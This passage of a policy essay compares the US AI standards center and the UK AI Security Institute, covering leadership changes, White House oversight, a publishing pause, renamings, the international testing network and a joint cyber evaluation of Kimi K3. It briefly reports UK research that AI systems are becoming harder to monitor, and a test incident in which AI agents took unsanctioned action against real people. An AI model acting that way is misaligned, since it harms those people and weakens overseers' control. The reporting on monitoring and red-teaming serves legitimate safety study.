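The two routes overlap in cybersecurity. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, according to the Journal's reporting, as cited in Gizmodo. The center may still contribute, since its agreements allow classified testing, and Reuters reported in October that it had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. But a company with a powerful new model now has to go to the NSA to find out whether the model is covered. This falls short of the single "front door" that OpenAI had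 proposed and Lutnick had seemed to promise.

### Two directors in four months

The center was poorly placed to defend its role in the spring and summer of 2026 because it kept losing its leaders. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April and lost the job four days later. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed Burns's departure on the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

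The suspicion is plausible. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. If hostility to the company was the reason, it did not extend to the center's testing agreement with Anthropic, which NIST presented in May as one basis for the new agreements.

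Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), he had been an adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after about three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall was there for an interim period, but in May NIST had called him simply "CAISI Director."

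In his letter, Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced out both Fall and Burns, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned. Both accounts of Fall's departure may be partly true. The evidence that the White House removed Burns is considerably stronger than the evidence that it removed Fall.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the center's acting director while still running the parent agency. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and Raman was already assessing candidates. In early November, more than three months later, the center still had no permanent director and had lost other staff, ABC News reported.

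### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters, citing another news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made its decisions on AI.

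ABC News carried a somewhat different account in November. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. They differ on whether anyone would formally change jobs, but in both the White House office would give the instructions.

White House involvement seems to have started well before October. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns left and Fall arrived. If so, the autumn plan mostly strengthened an existing arrangement, and Lutnick had himself given up some control of the office.

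Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize decisions on matters as serious as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the center's findings might be softened or suppressed to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

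No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but Burns's removal and the restrictions on publishing suggest that political officials were willing to intervene in how the center was run. The worry about favors for industry may be too narrow, because an office under political control could be used to punish a company as easily as to protect one. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, and the administration had treated Anthropic harshly.

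Others see an advantage in the new arrangement, because an office closer to the president may have more prominence and perhaps more funding. The argument about prominence is fairly strong, because Kratsios and Cairncross are two of the officials the NSA director must consult when deciding which models are covered. The order had left the Commerce Department out of that decision, but the center's results could reach it through them.

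The argument about money is less convincing because Congress decides how much the center gets. White House support might help with a future budget request, but Obernolte and others were already seeking more money for the center without such a move.

The choice of supervisors is also a problem, because neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is an obvious supporter of a strong, open testing office. Kratsios had told Congress that he wanted the center to concentrate on standards, and Cairncross was one of the officials who told it to stop publishing its test results. By October Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government, so it was not clear that even Kratsios and Cairncross would make the final decisions.

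### Has the center stopped publishing?

The restrictions on publishing became known on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The center would continue to test models and share its results within the government. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

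The case for some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed report on a model's abilities might help an attacker, and companies would hesitate to hand over unreleased products if the center published too much about them. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted the need to protect national security but asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the center publish "to the extent possible". In his letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

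Khanna followed on 13 August with a letter asking Lutnick why the center had been blocked from publishing model assessments and why documents about its agreements had disappeared. His main complaint was about testing for Chinese propaganda. The AI Action Plan had told the center to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", but according to press reports, the center had dropped this subject from its latest published evaluations. Khanna asked whether it would test for propaganda in future and set a deadline of 1 September.

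The Commerce Department has been slow to answer such letters. Zoe Lofgren complained in October that it had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint covered the whole department, not the center specifically.

In November the Associated Press went further than the Journal, reporting that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The center's output, shown below, does not support so broad a claim. The AP also dated the first questions from Congress to August, although Budd had written in June.

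| Publication | Kind | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Test of a Chinese model | 1 May 2026, before the reported pause |
| Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Test of a Chinese model | After the model's release on 16 June |
| Assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with the UK AISI | Test of a Chinese model | July 2026 |
| Practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation | General guidance | After the autumn renaming |
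| Draft practices for evaluating uplift | General guidance | 24 November 2026 |

The last item appeared after the Associated Press story, so it cannot count against what the reporters wrote. The two summer assessments can, because they are reports on particular models, the kind of publication the Journal had described as paused. The one on Kimi K3 was also critical of the model, finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting "offensive cyber operations", as Khanna quoted.

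The pause therefore either ended quickly or did not apply to Chinese models. The second seems somewhat more likely, because Khanna was still asking about blocked reports in August. Publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models also suits an administration that wants customers to choose American ones.

All three models in the table are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so the center doesn't need an agreement with a developer to test them. None of these publications reports results from the center's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and the other American companies.

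It is harder to say how much of that secrecy began in June. The two earlier reports that Budd cited, from September 2025 and May 2026, were both about DeepSeek. The pause may have stopped reports the center was preparing on American models, but those two examples do not show that it had regularly published such reports since the renaming.

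## The British renaming and the international network

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), would become the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. This was almost four months before Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name, so Britain did not copy the change, although both governments may have been responding to the same politics.

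### What Kyle announced

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

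In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and that it was not their job to decide what counted as bias or discrimination. But the staff would still study how AI could undermine human control, a subject that Lutnick's list would later leave out. Kyle said that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic".

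Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is partly right, because security was one of the institute's original purposes, but the government had also promised a wider remit. When the government set up the institute in 2023, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

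### British reactions

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, objected most directly. He was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. LBC reported that he pointed to scandals over biased systems in countries including Australia and the Netherlands, and said it was unclear whether anyone else in government planned to deal with such harms.

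Asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the minister Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use, under rules that include equality law (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach covers a biased hiring tool reasonably well, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking a frontier model for bias before companies build such tools on it.

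Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was less hostile to the change itself. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), she welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defense. She worried that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would get these systems approved too early, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. On the same day, Kyle had announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. A different government unit ran the partnership, but Anthropic also gives the UK AISI models to test.

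The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors wider use of AI, had the opposite complaint, that the institute still focused too narrowly on risk. Ayesha Bhatti, its head of UK and EU digital policy, thought the institute should have become an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI (ITIF, *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, 2025).

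The trade press saw the renaming as a move towards the US position. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* connected it with Britain's refusal, the same week, to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and inferred that Britain, like the United States, was prioritising innovation with little regulation. The headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, claimed a bigger change than Kyle had described. Meyer writes that the institute's original aims included addressing the risks of chemical and biological weapons and of losing control over a superintelligent system, and Kyle kept all of these.

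### The two offices compared

| Subject | UK AISI | The US center |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for "safety" | "Security" | "Standards and Innovation" |
| Regulation | Advisory role; ministers leave most rules to existing regulators | No power to regulate; a duty to oppose "burdensome" foreign rules |
| Risks studied | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of human control | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, adversaries' AI systems |
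| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director who also runs NIST |
| Budget | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Recent publications | Findings from tests before release, research on oversight | Tests of Chinese models, general guidance |

The center's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to spend £60 million a year on UK AISI until 2029–30, or about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

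The gap may soon widen. Britain's latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government did not say how much of the money the institute would get.

The contrast in leadership is real but easy to overstate. The UK AISI also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, in December 2025. By November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

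Critics in Washington fear that reporting to the White House will lead to softened or suppressed findings. In Britain, the prime minister asked the institute to publish its letter warning about companies using AI to build their next models, and read parts of it aloud to a parliamentary committee (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). An institute close to political leaders can therefore still publish warnings, although this prime minister agreed with the warning and had good reason to publicize it.

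The British and American governments sounded more alike on regulation in 2025 than they do now. Kyle promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access", and Lutnick could have said the same. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being on "a delicate path" by October 2026, as calls for regulation grew louder.

### Did both countries make the same move?

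Both governments moved their testing bodies towards national security and away from social harms, and both kept testing voluntary. Britain was more explicit about bias, which Lutnick's list of duties does not mention.

The UK AISI's later research is the best reason to doubt that the two changes were the same. In May 2026 the institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how people oversee AI systems and how that oversight could weaken. It then tracked the problem in its own tests of unreleased frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

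The institute's summary of that work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that "alignment is not solved", meaning that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. It also mentions an incident in the institute's own testing in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. This is the kind of AI safety work that Carvão and his coauthors feared the United States was abandoning. The institute still calls itself an organization for "AI safety and security research" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

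Kyle had included human control in the definition of security, so the research seems to show only that the institute kept to its new mandate. That inclusion is also the main difference from the American case. Britain changed the institute's name and dropped bias but kept loss of human control, the most speculative risk on its list, while Lutnick's preference for "demonstrable" risks made such work harder to justify in the United States. The American center has since published some related guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

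*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes Britain as less cautious than the EU but "more willing to address risks than the US". The two institutes' records since 2025 fit that description fairly well.

### How the international network began

The two offices also belong to an international network of government testing bodies, which Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, launched at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany had signed the network's founding document and were possible members, but the United States confirmed Kenya as the last initial member instead.

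The Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting in San Francisco that November, and the US AISI became the first chair. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described themselves as technical organizations in their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) and agreed to work together on research, testing methods and the interpretation of results.

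The US AISI, which chaired the network, was absent from the next big event, the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Members had discussed their plans for the summit in San Francisco. A few days before it opened, sources told Reuters that the Trump administration had canceled the trips of US AISI staff (*Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff*, 2025). Vice President JD Vance led the US delegation, which included officials from the White House science office.

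The administration had dropped everyone from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments from the summit, so the decision may not have been aimed at the institute in particular. Still, the United States chaired the network, and its technical staff missed a summit that the network had spent months preparing for.

### What a joint test involves

The network's joint exercises mainly test the institutes' own evaluation methods. Institutes agree on a model and a set of tasks, run the tasks in the same way, and then vary the language or settings to see how much the results change. If two governments get different scores for the same model, they need to know whether the difference comes from the model or the method.

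American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, in 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are errors about material the model has been given. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch.

A second exercise followed in February 2025. The third, the largest at the time, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Other members translated the tasks and checked the scores by hand. Two AI models also judged the agents' behavior, but they disagreed with the human checkers 23 to 28 percent of the time, too often to replace them (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*).

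Britain led the cybersecurity half of the testing. It worked with Australia and the EU's AI Office to run two models through existing tests, while other members studied the transcripts. Technical faults occurred in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed, so the test environment may have caused some of the failures.

The list of participants includes all nine other members but not the United States. The United States had helped lead the first exercise but apparently did not take part in this one, the largest. The UK AISI did not explain the absence, which could reflect a decision in Washington or just a small office with a shrinking staff.

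### The network drops "safety" too

Members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) treated the new name as part of a wider trend.

The British government explained the change more blandly in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, saying that the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that Britain would become its coordinator. The government did not say whether Washington had asked for the change. A name about measurement suits NIST, and probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

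The work that followed was about measurement. Members agreed that evaluators should set clear objectives, make their tests repeatable and consider different languages and cultures, but they could not settle how much information evaluators should share (UK AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). NIST publicized this list of agreements and open questions when the network published it in February 2026.

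In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, written for independent evaluators. The guidance builds on several earlier publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States no longer led the network, but NIST, the center's parent agency, still supplied one of its main technical sources.

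### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American offices have cooperated more closely than the network's record suggests. They worked with the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers on a paper about a public competition to attack AI agents (CAISI, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*). Later, on 23 July 2026, they published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier.

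*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two kinds of test. The first measured whether models could exploit 41 recent flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the 24 percent scored by GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. The second simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

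The evaluators called the results preliminary. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which probably required the developers' help. The comparison is therefore a small exception to the center's recent silence about American models. In earlier tests, the most capable closed-weight models, which outsiders cannot download, had finished the simulated attack in six or seven out of ten attempts.

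This was a convenient subject for both governments, since neither had to publish anything awkward about an American company.

### Shared tests and foreign rules

Under the Commerce Department's June 2025 statement, the center must cooperate with foreign governments on testing and resist their "burdensome" regulation of American technology. These duties may not conflict. The Biden administration had promoted the network as a way to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". If governments trust one another's tests, companies may face fewer of them.

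OpenAI has made a similar case, arguing that frontier AI must be developed in close collaboration with allied governments. It also said its work with the American and British offices had improved the security of its products. OpenAI benefits from being seen to cooperate, but it would have little reason to praise both offices if it saw one as a foreign regulator.

*The Paris Summit*, an analysis from the Brussels think tank EPC, was much gloomier. It said international alignment on AI was "cracking under the pressures of Trumpian politics", and reported that the American delegation in Paris had objected to mentions of existential risk and a role for the United Nations. This forecast may well be right for political declarations. The technical work has held up better, perhaps because people can agree on how to score a test without agreeing on what a government should forbid.

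Still, a government can write an agreed method into its rules. The EU's AI Office takes part in the network's exercises and also oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, so the center's work could improve the methods of a regulator it has orders to resist.

Britain may make the conflict urgent sooner. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", including checks by independent experts on how developers manage risks. He offered other countries the UK AISI's expertise and said the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Under Lutnick's mandate, the center is to pursue American "dominance" of such standards. Burnham's proposals are not yet rules, and the center could try to shape them, but it has a much smaller budget than the UK AISI and no permanent director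 to send to the negotiations.

The United States was still on the network's list of members in July 2026, and there is no sign that it has left since. But Britain coordinates the group, and other members are doing more of the visible work. After San Diego, the national institutes of Singapore, Canada and France wrote papers on the questions the network had left open.
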